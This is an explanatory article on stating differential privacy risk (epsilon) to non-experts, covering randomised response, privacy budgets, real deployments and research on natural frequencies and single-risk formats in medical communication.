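# Explaining differential privacy risk to non-experts with natural frequencies

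## Differential privacy, epsilon and the ways to state a risk

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about statistics, machine-learning models and anything else that an organisation computes from people's data. It guarantees that the output of an analysis is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one person. A number called epsilon, written ε, limits how much the two likelihoods can differ, so a smaller ε means that an output can reveal less about anyone. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006. Apple, Google and Microsoft have since used it to gather statistics from phones, browsers and computers, and the US Census Bureau used it to publish results of the 2020 census. The Bureau's use may be over for now, because an order of June 2026 forbids it to add random noise to any statistical product (reproduced in Desfontaines, *Banning noise will be a disaster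 for statistical data products*). In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

Epsilon has no unit, and most data subjects (the people whose data an organisation collects or analyses) cannot tell whether an epsilon of 2 is high. Researchers have therefore tried to restate epsilon as a risk. Some state that risk as a count, such as "39 out of 100", hoping that people understand counts more easily than probabilities.

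### Randomised response

The simplest example of differential privacy is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, about forty years before differential privacy was defined. It is a way of asking people about things they would rather hide. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) contains a version with two coin flips. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever hidden income from the tax office. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

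Half the time, the first coin leads to the true answer being recorded. In half of the remaining cases, the second coin gives the true answer by chance. The recorded answer is therefore true with a probability of 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. Nobody can prove from a single "yes" that the person's true answer is yes, because the second coin could have produced it.

The researcher can still estimate how many people in the whole group hid income. If 100 of the 1,000 people did, about 75 of them will have a "yes" on record, and so will about 225 of the other 900, for a total of about 300. The researcher knows the odds of the coin flips, which would produce about 250 yeses if nobody had hidden income. Each person who did hide income adds half a "yes" on average, so the estimate is (300 − 250) × 2 = 100.

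A respondent's record shows "yes" with probability 0.75 if she hid income and 0.25 if she did not, so a recorded "yes" is three times as likely if she hid income. A recorded "no" is three times as likely if she did not. Epsilon (ε) is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio, which here is ln 3, or about 1.1.

*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the general formula as ε = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the record is true. At p = 0.5, the record is pure noise and ε is zero. ε is about 4.6 at p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

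### The definition

The same comparison of ratios gives the general definition. Write M for a procedure that involves some randomness, D1 and D2 for two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S for any set of outputs that M could produce. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

P[M(D1) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D2) in S]

In words, the probability of getting an output in S from the first dataset is at most e^ε times the probability of getting one from the second, where e is about 2.718. The condition covers every pair, so it also holds with D1 and D2 swapped, and one person's data can't raise or lower the probability of any result by more than that factor. The datasets may differ because one person is missing from the second or, as in the tax survey, because one person's true answer is different. *From Theory to Comprehension* (Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner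 and Tschorsch, 2024) also uses ε = ln 3 as its example, for which any result is at most three times as likely with a given person in the data as without.

Because ε is an exponent, the factor grows much faster than ε. For small values it is roughly 1 + ε, so an ε of 0.1 lets a probability rise by about a tenth. In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) calculate that the factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 20 at ε = 3, about 148 at ε = 5, and more than three million at ε = 15.

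The factor also limits how much an observer can learn. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, an observer multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* gives a short derivation showing that an output can multiply anyone's odds by at most e^ε. In the tax survey, an observer who knows only that 100 people in 1,000 hid income starts with odds of 1 to 9 about any respondent, a probability of 10% (the prior). A recorded "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25% (the posterior).

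Differential privacy still allows people to learn about a population. A differentially private study can show that smoking causes cancer, and its readers can then infer that any smoker has a higher risk of cancer, including smokers who never took part. Dwork and colleagues count that as knowledge about a population. The guarantee covers only what an analysis reveals because a particular person's data were in it.

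### Noise on totals, and who adds it

Randomised response scrambles every answer. An organisation that already holds the true answers can instead compute a total and scramble only that, usually by adding Laplace noise. This is a random number, most often close to zero, whose probability falls off exponentially in both directions. For example, a hospital reporting how many patients have a rare disease would add such a number to the count (example from Khavkin and Toch, 2025, *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*).

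The amount of noise follows from the definition. One patient can change the count by at most one. If the average size of the noise is 1/ε, changing the true count by one changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. A smaller ε means more noise. The published count differs from the true count by 1 on average at ε = 1, and by 10 at ε = 0.1.

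Who adds the noise matters a good deal to data subjects. In the central model, people hand over their exact data and trust the collector to add noise before publishing anything (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021, *I need a better description*). The collector's analysts can see the raw data, and so can anyone who gets into the database, legally or not. The Census Bureau and Uber have used this model. In the local model, each person's own device adds the noise before sending anything, so the collector never holds the true answers, and a thief who copied the database would get only noisy ones. Randomised response is a local method, and Apple, Google and Microsoft have all used local collection.

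Local collection is less accurate because noise is added to each of the thousand answers instead of once to the total. In the tax survey with ε = ln 3, the two-coin estimate of 100 tax evaders has a standard error of about 27 people. If a trusted collector added Laplace noise to the true count at the same ε, the standard error would be about 1.3. Organisations that collect locally tend to recover some of this accuracy by using a larger ε. Among the deployments that Khavkin and Toch surveyed, local systems had significantly higher values of ε than central ones.

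### Adding up epsilon

Each further release about the same people gives an observer another chance to learn about them, and the privacy losses add up. Suppose the tax survey asks the same people its question twice, with new coin flips each time. Someone who hid income is 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely to answer yes both times as someone who did not. The factors multiply, so the epsilons add, and the total is ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, or about 2.2.

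Because the ε values of successive analyses add up, an organisation can set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop when it reaches that total. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a budget of 2 allows two analyses at ε = 1 each, or one at ε = 1 and two noisier ones at ε = ½ each. After that, the organisation should retire the dataset.

A privacy budget often covers only a limited period, which is easy to miss. Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, describes Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, which used an epsilon of 0.44 for each of up to six measures a day, for a total of up to 2.64 per person per day. For someone who contributed to all six measures every day for a month, the daily totals would add up to about 79. More precise accounting methods can often show that the true total is lower, but it still grows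 with every release.

### Why data subjects need the number

Two organisations can both truthfully call their products differentially private even if one protects people almost perfectly and the other hardly at all, because the strength of the protection depends on ε. For example, an observer might know everyone's data except one person's, and think there is a 10% chance that this person hid income. At ε = 0.1, no output can raise that estimate above about 11%. The limit rises to 25% at ε = ln 3 and to over 99% at ε = 7.

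Real products cover that whole range and more. Desfontaines lists a release of statistics about Russian Wikipedia editors at ε = 0.1 and Apple's collection of newly typed words at 16 per user per day. He also lists a LinkedIn tool for marketers that can reach 34.9 per analyst in a month, and a Google system for selecting text on Android phones with a reported ε "in the hundreds". These figures are not directly comparable, because some cover everything about a person and others only a day's activity or a single event. Khavkin and Toch found a median ε of 0.1 in academic papers, 2.7 in commercial products and 5.8 in releases by governments and non-profit bodies. A quarter of the commercial deployments gave no reason for the value they used.

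Experts disagree on how large ε can be before it stops giving useful protection. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed twelve experts, whose answers for the usual range of ε ran from 0.001 to 20. Five thought 4 or less was common or ideal. One called anything above 10 "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for data with many variables. A large ε means that the mathematical guarantee rules out little, but it doesn't prove that data have leaked, because ε only limits the worst case and actual attacks may do much less. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, wrote that many large deployments had ended up with parameters that give "little if any meaningful privacy".

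Publishing ε is a first step. In 2019, Dwork and colleagues called for a public register of epsilons, partly so that people could compare organisations before sharing their data, and a prototype went online in September 2025. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, helped to develop it and filled their own version, designed for specialists, with 21 deployments. Eight of the ten experts who gave Dibia and colleagues an opinion thought that ε also matters to the general public, but the same interviews contain many complaints that the public cannot understand it.

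### One risk in four formats

Turning ε into a risk requires a formula, some assumptions about the observer, and a choice of wording, because the same risk can be expressed in several ways. In the tax survey, the risk that a person with a recorded "yes" really hid income can be stated as follows.

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 25% of people with a recorded "yes" hid income. |
| Simple frequency | 25 out of 100 people with a recorded "yes" hid income. |
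| 1-in-X | 1 in 4 people with a recorded "yes" hid income. |
| Natural frequency | Of 1,000 people, 100 hid income, and 75 of these have a recorded "yes". Of the 900 who did not, 225 also have a recorded "yes". So of the 300 people with a recorded "yes", 75 hid income. |

A simple frequency is a single risk stated as a count out of a total. The 1-in-X format is a simple frequency that keeps the first number at 1 and varies only the second. A natural frequency comes from following one population through its subgroups and counting people at each step, without rescaling any group to 100.

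All four wordings describe the same risk, but only the natural frequency includes the base rate, which is that 100 in 1,000 people have the trait. This shows readers that the recorded "yes" raised the probability from 10% to 25%. Someone who reads only "25%", "25 out of 100" or "1 in 4" cannot tell whether the recorded answer raised the probability, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Natural frequencies also make it harder to lose track of the reference class, the set of people or things that a count is "out of". In this survey, a recorded answer has a 75% chance of being true, but a recorded "yes" has a 25% chance. The first figure is out of all 1,000 answers, of which 750 are correct (75 yeses and 675 noes). The second is out of the 300 recorded yeses, of which 75 are correct.

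Rescaling "75 of the 300" to "25 out of 100" and dropping the earlier steps turns a natural frequency into a simple frequency, which still uses whole numbers but has no base rate. The psychological evidence for using counts is strongest for natural frequencies, but experiments on privacy have mostly shown people simple frequencies.

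## The medical test problems: the evidence for natural frequencies

Most of the evidence for natural frequencies comes from problems about medical tests. A doctor looking at a patient's positive test result is in much the same position as someone who sees a recorded "yes" in the tax survey. Each has a result that is sometimes wrong, knows roughly how common the trait is, and wants to know how likely this person is to have it.

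### The bowel-cancer test

The hemoccult test looks for hidden blood in the stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) gives three figures for it. The prevalence, or base rate, is 0.3%. The sensitivity is 50%, meaning that half of the people with cancer test positive. The false positive rate is 3%, meaning that 3% of the people without cancer also test positive. How likely is someone with a positive test to have cancer?

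Anyone working in probabilities needs the whole of Bayes' rule to answer this. The probability of having cancer and testing positive is 0.003 × 0.5. The probability of not having cancer and still testing positive is 0.997 × 0.03. The answer is the share of all positive tests that come from people with cancer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048

The natural frequency version of the problem starts with 10,000 people. Of these, 30 have bowel cancer, and 15 of the 30 test positive. Of the other 9,970, about 300 test positive. So 15 of the about 315 people who test positive have cancer, which is again about 5%.

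Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave this problem to 48 German physicians, 24 with probabilities and 24 with natural frequencies. Answers from the probability group ranged from 1% to 99%. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that only one physician in that group came close to the right answer. In the natural frequency group, 16 found it.

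Doctors had done badly on such problems before. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The right answer is about 2%, but the most common reply was 95%. In 1982, David Eddy reported that 95 of 100 physicians put the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at between 70% and 80%, although his figures imply less than 8%. Psychologists called this base-rate neglect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already concluded in 1972 that people do not follow Bayes' rule at all.

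### Students and physicians

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, blamed the percentages instead. They recruited 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, and wrote 15 problems on subjects such as mammograms, pregnancy tests and drunk drivers. Each problem came in four versions, two with probabilities and two with natural frequencies. In each format, one version gave the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, or the corresponding counts. The other gave only the two figures needed for the final division. For the bowel-cancer test, those would be 15 and 315 out of every 10,000 people, or 0.15% and 3.15%.

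Every student solved each problem in two of its versions, a week apart. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called an answer Bayesian only if it matched Bayes' rule to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid way of reaching it, so lucky guesses did not count. These were the shares of Bayesian answers:

| Format | Three pieces of information | Two pieces of information |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
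| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

Students did better with natural frequencies on all 15 problems. Their notes also show how some of them went wrong. Some calculated only the share of people who have both the disease and a positive test, which for bowel cancer would be 0.15%. Some gave the sensitivity as the answer (50%), and others subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity (47%). The last two mistakes ignore the base rate.

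The 48 physicians had practised for 14 years on average, and some ran clinics. Each worked on four problems, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. The problems were about bowel cancer, breast cancer, an inflammatory disease of the spine and a metabolic disorder in newborns. The physicians gave the Bayesian answer 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. One physician said of the natural frequencies, "A first grader could do this!" The physicians also took about a quarter longer on the problems stated in probabilities.

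The physicians also made different kinds of mistakes with the two formats. With probabilities, 38 of the 96 answers either repeated the sensitivity or subtracted the false positive rate from it. Only 10 of the 96 answers with natural frequencies did so, and the most common mistake was to repeat the base rate, which is a much smaller error for a rare disease. When the physicians did not reason by Bayes' rule, their answers were off by an average of 51 percentage points with probabilities and a still large 29 points with natural frequencies.

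Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the same four problems to 96 people in medical training, nearly all of them advanced students. Participants who had heard of Bayes' rule did little better than those who had not, giving the Bayesian answer 49% of the time compared with 47%.

Health professionals also make mistakes of this kind when advising patients. One of the researchers visited 20 German public health centres as a client at low risk of HIV and asked each counsellor what a positive test would mean. Fifteen of the 20 said it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he had the virus. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer suggest explaining the result by describing 10,000 men like him. One has the virus and will almost certainly test positive, and one of the uninfected men will also test positive. A positive result would therefore mean about a 50% chance of infection.

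### Easier arithmetic, or a mind made for counting

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave two reasons for the effect. One is that natural frequencies make the arithmetic easier. In that format, a reader of the bowel-cancer problem has to add 15 and 300, then divide 15 by the total. With probabilities, the reader also has to multiply twice, and every number is a fraction.

Natural frequencies also let the reader ignore the base rate, because the counts already include it. Suppose bowel cancer were twice as common and the test worked just as well. Of 10,000 people, 60 would have cancer, and 30 of them would test positive, along with about 298 of the others. So about 30 of the 328 people who tested positive, or 9%, would have cancer. A reader needs only those two counts to work this out. The sensitivity and false positive rate would still be 50% and 3%, so a reader who looked only at them would miss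 the change.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's other reason is evolutionary. They describe an experienced physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she can compare the 8 cases with the 95 without using percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call this way of learning, in which someone meets cases one by one and keeps count, natural sampling, and the resulting counts are natural frequencies. Bees, ducks and rats respond to how often things happen when they look for food, while percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. If human minds evolved to work with counts, testing people with percentages would be like typing binary numbers into a pocket calculator designed for ordinary ones and concluding from the wrong results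 that it can't multiply.

The argument from arithmetic has some direct support. Cutting the information to two figures removes several steps from the probability version but only an addition from the natural-frequency version. The students' results rose by 12 percentage points with probabilities and by 4 with natural frequencies. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. With two figures, both formats need just one division, and the students still did better with natural frequencies, by 50% to 28%. Dividing 0.15% by 3.15% may be harder than seeing that 15 of 315 people have cancer, or the students may not have realised that they should divide at all.

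The evolutionary argument is much harder to test. Today's students learned counting several years before percentages, so they would probably find counts easier whether or not evolution played a part.

### Counts that do not help

Not every count is a natural frequency, and this has caused much confusion. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer give a version of the bowel-cancer problem that restates the original percentages as counts out of 10,000, with a base rate of 30, a sensitivity of 5,000 and a false positive rate of 300. The 5,000 and the 300 come from two imaginary groups of equal size, one with cancer and one without, although the real group without cancer is more than 300 times as large as the group with it. A reader who combined these counts as if they were natural frequencies would get 5,000 out of 5,300, or 94%. To get the right answer, the reader has to bring the base rate back in by multiplying,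 as with probabilities.

In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) call such figures normalised. Researchers also produce normalised figures when they test 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 without it, because they have chosen the base rate.

Percentages of a group are also normalised, even when the wording mentions people, as in "80% of women with breast cancer will get positive mammographies". In a second experiment in 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared such statements with probabilities about a single person. Fifteen students gave 540 answers in each format. Referring to a group did not increase the number of Bayesian answers, which was 60 with group percentages and 66 with single-person probabilities.

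A single count is not a natural frequency either, and Hoffrage and colleagues warn against using "1 of 10" alone as an example. The medical test problems therefore provide no evidence for using a statement such as "39 out of 100" on its own. Other research deals with single risks of that kind.

In 1999, Lewis and Keren gave people either natural frequencies or normalised counts, and found more Bayesian answers with natural frequencies. They concluded that counts as such do not cause the improvement. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that they had never claimed counts as such did, and that the result supported their claim about natural frequencies.

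Lewis and Keren also thought that people benefit from "joint statements", which give the number of cases with two features at once, such as cancer and a positive test. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered with their 1995 results. The probability version with two figures contains a joint statement, yet only 28% of its answers were Bayesian. This is a good answer to the claim that joint statements explain everything, but they may still explain part of the effect, since only 16% of answers were Bayesian with ordinary probabilities.

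Lewis and Keren also argued that probabilities are easier to reuse. If a test's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same everywhere, a doctor who moves to a new group of patients needs only the new base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that in medicine these rates often change with the base rate. Mammograms, for example, miss more cancers in younger women, who also have less breast cancer. This reply is weaker for randomised response. In the tax survey, the coins fix the two rates at 75% and 25% however many people hid income, so only the base rate can vary. Anyone who explains such a survey in natural frequencies has to choose one base rate and redo the counts for any other.

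Mellers and McGraw accepted that natural frequencies help but thought the advantage depends on the event being rare, which they defined as a probability of 5% or less. They tested this with the cab problem, in which 15% of cabs are blue and a witness reports seeing a blue one. Natural frequencies gave almost no advantage there. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage then re-examined their own 15 problems, four of which had base rates of 15% or more. Natural frequencies again helped little with the cab problem, but they helped more with the other three, even at a base rate of 80%. The weak effect seems specific to the cab problem, and they could not explain it.

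### Visible subsets

The longest dispute is about why natural frequencies work. Some psychologists think the counts matter less than the way natural frequencies show one group inside another. For example, the 15 people who test positive are among the 30 with cancer, who are among the 10,000. On this nested-sets account, anything that makes the subsets easy to see should help, whether or not it uses frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews almost three decades of this argument.

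Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) found that people did better when the question made them work out both parts of the answer. In the bowel-cancer problem, these would be how many people test positive and how many of those have cancer. The same experiments also showed that "chances" could help as much as frequencies. For example, a person might have 30 chances in 10,000 of having cancer, and 15 of those 30 chances go with a positive test. Barbey and Sloman proposed that visible subsets help because they prompt people to reason deliberately, whereas ordinary probabilities tend to set off a quick, intuitive judgement that leaves out the base rate.

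Defenders of natural frequencies have replied that subsets were part of their theory from the start. They can also point out that chances arranged in subsets are whole numbers with the base rate left in, so they lead to the same easy calculation. Experiments with chances therefore weaken the evolutionary argument more than the arithmetic one, because if people do just as well with chances that nobody has counted, it is harder to believe that the mind needs counts of real events.

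Some later evidence favours the nested-sets side. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training experiment by Sirota and others, in which some students practised with chances and others with frequencies. Between 64% and 74% then solved new problems, with no sign of a difference between the two kinds of training. Diagrams also raise the share of right answers, on average from 4% to 26% when the problem uses probabilities and from 24% to 47% when it uses natural frequencies. A diagram with probabilities does about as well as natural frequencies without a diagram. But seeing the subsets is not enough either, because many diagrams that show them correctly still leave most people with the wrong answer.

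Someone explaining a privacy risk can largely leave this dispute to the psychologists, because both sides would advise starting from one population and showing its subgroups. Neither side gives a reason to expect a lone "39 out of 100" to help much.

### Why most people still fail

Natural frequencies usually help less than they did in the early studies. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs pooled the results of many earlier studies. On average, people solved 4% of the problems when they were given probabilities and 24% when they were given natural frequencies. The success rate was six times higher with natural frequencies, but about three in four answers were still wrong.

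Results also vary widely around the average. In one study of Down syndrome screening, no midwife solved the problem even with natural frequencies. In another study, almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 American college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. If the same is true of the general public, natural frequencies will be least helpful to the people who struggle most with percentages.

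Even easy arithmetic puts people off. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a 2015 review, describes experiments by Ayal and Beyth-Marom in which success fell sharply once a problem needed more than one operation. The bowel-cancer problem in natural frequencies needs two, an addition and a division, unless the reader can leave the answer as "15 out of 315".

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked at what people write down when they fail. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, one problem in probabilities and one in natural frequencies. The students had to show their calculations. In 49% of the problems with natural frequencies, they turned the counts back into probabilities and calculated with those. This is how often each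 combination led to the right answer:

| Format of the problem | Calculated with natural frequencies | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
| Probabilities | 53% | 13% |

Weber and colleagues attribute this to schooling. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, so they use the familiar method even when given an easier one, and some may suspect that plain counts are not proper mathematics. Students who were better at maths got more answers right but switched to probabilities about as often as the rest.

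The table probably overstates how much the choice of method matters, because the students chose their own method, and those who saw the easy way may have understood the problem better to begin with. The question also asked for a "proportion", which encourages students to answer with a percentage. Most earlier studies asked for an answer in the form "___ out of ___", which makes switching less likely.

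Training can overcome much of this. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the share of 160 gynaecologists who could work out what a positive mammogram means rose from 21% to 87% after they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. Hoffrage and colleagues cite the same figures as though the format alone had made the difference, which overstates how much it can help untrained readers. Training in Bayes' formula also works, but people tend to forget it. In a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, people who had learned to draw natural frequencies still solved about 90% of the problems five weeks later, while those who had learned the formula had fallen to about 20%. More recently, Kim and colleagues trained South Korean medical students in one method or the other, and both groups reached about 86%. However, few people who read a privacy notice will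 have had such training.

### The wording around the numbers

The most serious recent challenge to this evidence concerns the wording of the problems. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) report seven online experiments with 4,909 British adults. They took natural-frequency medical problems from earlier research and reworded them without changing the numbers.

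One problem was about a prenatal test for Down syndrome. The older version explained at some length that the test can miss a case, then gave the number of positive results as "12 of every 15 such women". The new version named the group each time and left out the explanations. It also introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two numbers. The right answer is 12 out of 811, which 1.5% of participants found with the older wording and 27.6% found with the new wording.

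In three of the experiments, Sirota and colleagues also included a version with probabilities about a single person. Natural frequencies clearly beat probabilities only in the new wording. In the first of these experiments, about diabetes, participants solved 3.4% of the problems with probabilities, 1.0% with natural frequencies in the older wording, and 11.2% with natural frequencies in the new wording. In the third experiment, the figures were 2.7%, 1.5% and 12.3%, although there the new version also explained what causes false positives. In the last, about an unnamed genetic illness, they were 0.5%, 4.0% and 13.4%.

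Good wording was not enough on its own either. In their sixth experiment, Sirota and colleagues tested the new wording with both percentages and natural frequencies. Only 4.3% of participants solved the problem with percentages, compared with 22.7% with natural frequencies. So the problem has to use natural frequencies and also make clear which people each number refers to.

These success rates are far below those from Salzburg, and the test conditions probably explain some of the gap. The Salzburg students worked face to face with the researchers and spent about an hour on 15 problems. Sirota and colleagues paid participants in the first experiment 30 pence for a three-minute questionnaire and accepted only exact answers. People who come across a privacy notice are likely to give it about as much attention as the online participants gave the questionnaire, or less.

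The hard part is working out from the text which numbers to combine, not doing the arithmetic. In the fifth experiment, Sirota and colleagues also set the same calculation as a plain sum, and 87% of participants got it right. A writer can do the work for the reader by stating that of the 315 people who test positive, 15 have cancer.

The format may matter much less when readers don't have to calculate the result themselves. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which Kunzelmann and others gave advanced medical students diagrams that already contained all the relevant figures, so the students only had to find the right one. With one type of diagram, they succeeded 80% of the time with natural frequencies and 73% with probabilities. The students had more medical and statistical training than most data subjects, who might find it harder to pick out the right percentage.

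## Single risks stated as counts

The medical test problems require readers to combine several numbers, which natural frequencies make easier. A privacy notice usually states only one risk, so readers have nothing to combine, and any benefit of writing "5 out of 100" instead of "5%" must come from something else.

Researchers have tested whether the format of a number affects how well people understand it, how likely or worrying the risk feels, and what people decide to do. Understanding here means finding the number on the page, remembering it or calculating with it. These effects don't always occur together, so a risk can feel larger without being better understood. Nearly all the experiments are about health.

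### Understanding the number

In 2011, Akl and colleagues published a review of risk formats with Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They concluded that patients and health professionals understand natural frequencies better than probabilities. Their evidence for this came from problems about diagnostic and screening tests, so it has little bearing on a single risk stated on its own.

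The literature on single risks is large and untidy. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a primer for designers of patient decision aids, relied on the consensus of fourteen experts because there was too much research to review systematically. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) report in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that by 2021 a review for the same audience had to limit itself to selected topics. Their own project, Making Numbers Meaningful, set out to cover the whole field. It includes 316 articles, published up to 2020, that compared ways of telling lay people about health probabilities.

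The project found that no format was clearly best for understanding a single risk. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) collected six results on whether people could pick out or remember a number. In one of the best experiments, readers of a table of drug facts found percentages easier than counts. Another experiment found a slight advantage for counts, and a third found no difference. Eleven results on calculation were just as mixed.

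In four experiments, people comparing risks calculated more accurately when the counts shared a denominator (the 1,000 in "25 in 1,000"). It is easier to see that one risk is twice the other when they are written as "25 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000" than as "1 in 40" and "1 in 20". In the second pair, the larger risk has the smaller denominator, which can mislead a hurried reader.

Comparing risks is also the task on which counts do best against percentages. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people work out differences between risks more easily from counts per 100 or per 1,000 than from percentages or 1-in-X figures. But in one large experiment that they rated highly, people answered questions about differences better when a table gave percentages. Counts might help someone choose between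 two privacy settings, but there is little reason to expect them to help someone reading a single number.

Rounding probably matters more than the choice between counts and percentages. In one large study that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place, up to three. A risk calculated from epsilon often has many decimal places, which the writer of a notice can round off.

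### The 1-in-X effect

The format more clearly affects how large a risk feels. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, asked 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward to imagine that they had booked a trip to Kenya. Half read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and half that it was 5 in 1,000. The risks are equal, but on a scale from 1 to 7 the first group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the second at 3.1. Average worry was 5.2 in the first group and 4.2 in the second. Both groups thought malaria equally severe, so the format had changed how likely they thought infection was without changing their view of the disease.

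The effect might have come from something other than the number 1, and three further experiments dealt with the alternatives. The figures "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000" have different numbers of digits, so Pighin and colleagues tried "1 in 12" and "10 in 120" for the risk of having a child with Down syndrome. The 1-in-X version still felt larger, by 7.5 to 6.2 on an 11-point scale. It also has the smaller denominator, so they then compared pairs in which neither number began with 1:

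| Risk | First wording | Average rating | Second wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with Down syndrome | 3 in 48 | 3.9 | 10 in 160 | 3.7 |
| Domestic violence | 2 in 5 | 5.0 | 40 in 100 | 4.9 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A smaller denominator alone did not make the risk feel larger, so the single case is the likely cause. Pighin and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to imagine themselves, or someone they know, as the one person affected, but did not test this.

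In later work, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) accept that the effect exists but, as the title *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* suggests, think it is smaller than the first experiments implied. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) counted 16 results that showed the effect and six that did not, and rated the evidence as strong. Ten of the 16 and four of the six come from papers led by Pighin or Sirota, so more replications by other groups would strengthen the case.

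It isn't clear which format misleads people. 1 in 200 might make a risk feel too large, or 5 in 1,000 might make it feel too small. Pighin and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who also saw a picture of the risk gave ratings close to those for formats like 5 in 1,000. That argument assumes the picture gives people the right impression, which nobody can check without a standard for how large a risk should feel.

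### Neglecting the denominator

Older research seems to point the other way. In 1992, Kirkpatrick and Epstein reported that people would rather enter a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100 than one with 1 in 10, even though the chances are equal. Psychologists call this ratio bias, and many explain it by denominator neglect, in which people focus on the first number and give too little weight to the second.

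In the best-known example, from 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to judge how risky various causes of death were. He gave the death rates out of 100 in one session and out of 10,000 in another. People could rate a cause that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

Pighin and colleagues found that 1 in 200 feels larger than 5 in 1,000, the opposite of what would happen if people always neglected the denominator. They attribute the conflict with earlier studies to method. In most of those studies, people saw two versions of the same probability together and had to choose between them, which draws attention to whatever differs. Yamagishi separated his sessions by a week, but he gave the denominator only at the start of each one, so people may have stopped paying attention to it. A patient usually hears one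 number with its denominator and has nothing to compare it with. The reader of a privacy notice is in the same position, so Pighin's experiments are the better guide.

Ancker and colleagues looked at nine results on changing the denominator and found them too inconsistent to support any advice. So a writer cannot predict whether changing "5 out of 100" to "50 out of 1,000" will make the risk feel larger.

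Studies conflict on whether a risk seems more or less likely as a percentage than as a count. The same review found five results that compared percentages directly with counts such as "10 in 100", and none showed a difference in how likely the event seemed. It rated this evidence as strong too. Two newer studies did find a difference. In one, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), people rated the same risk lowest when it was given as a percentage. Their ratings were 11 percentage points higher for a count out of 100, 13 points higher for a count out of 1,000 and 30 points higher for 1 in X. The smallest risk tested was 0.1%, and the gaps between formats may have been narrowing at that level, so these figures may not hold for rarer events.

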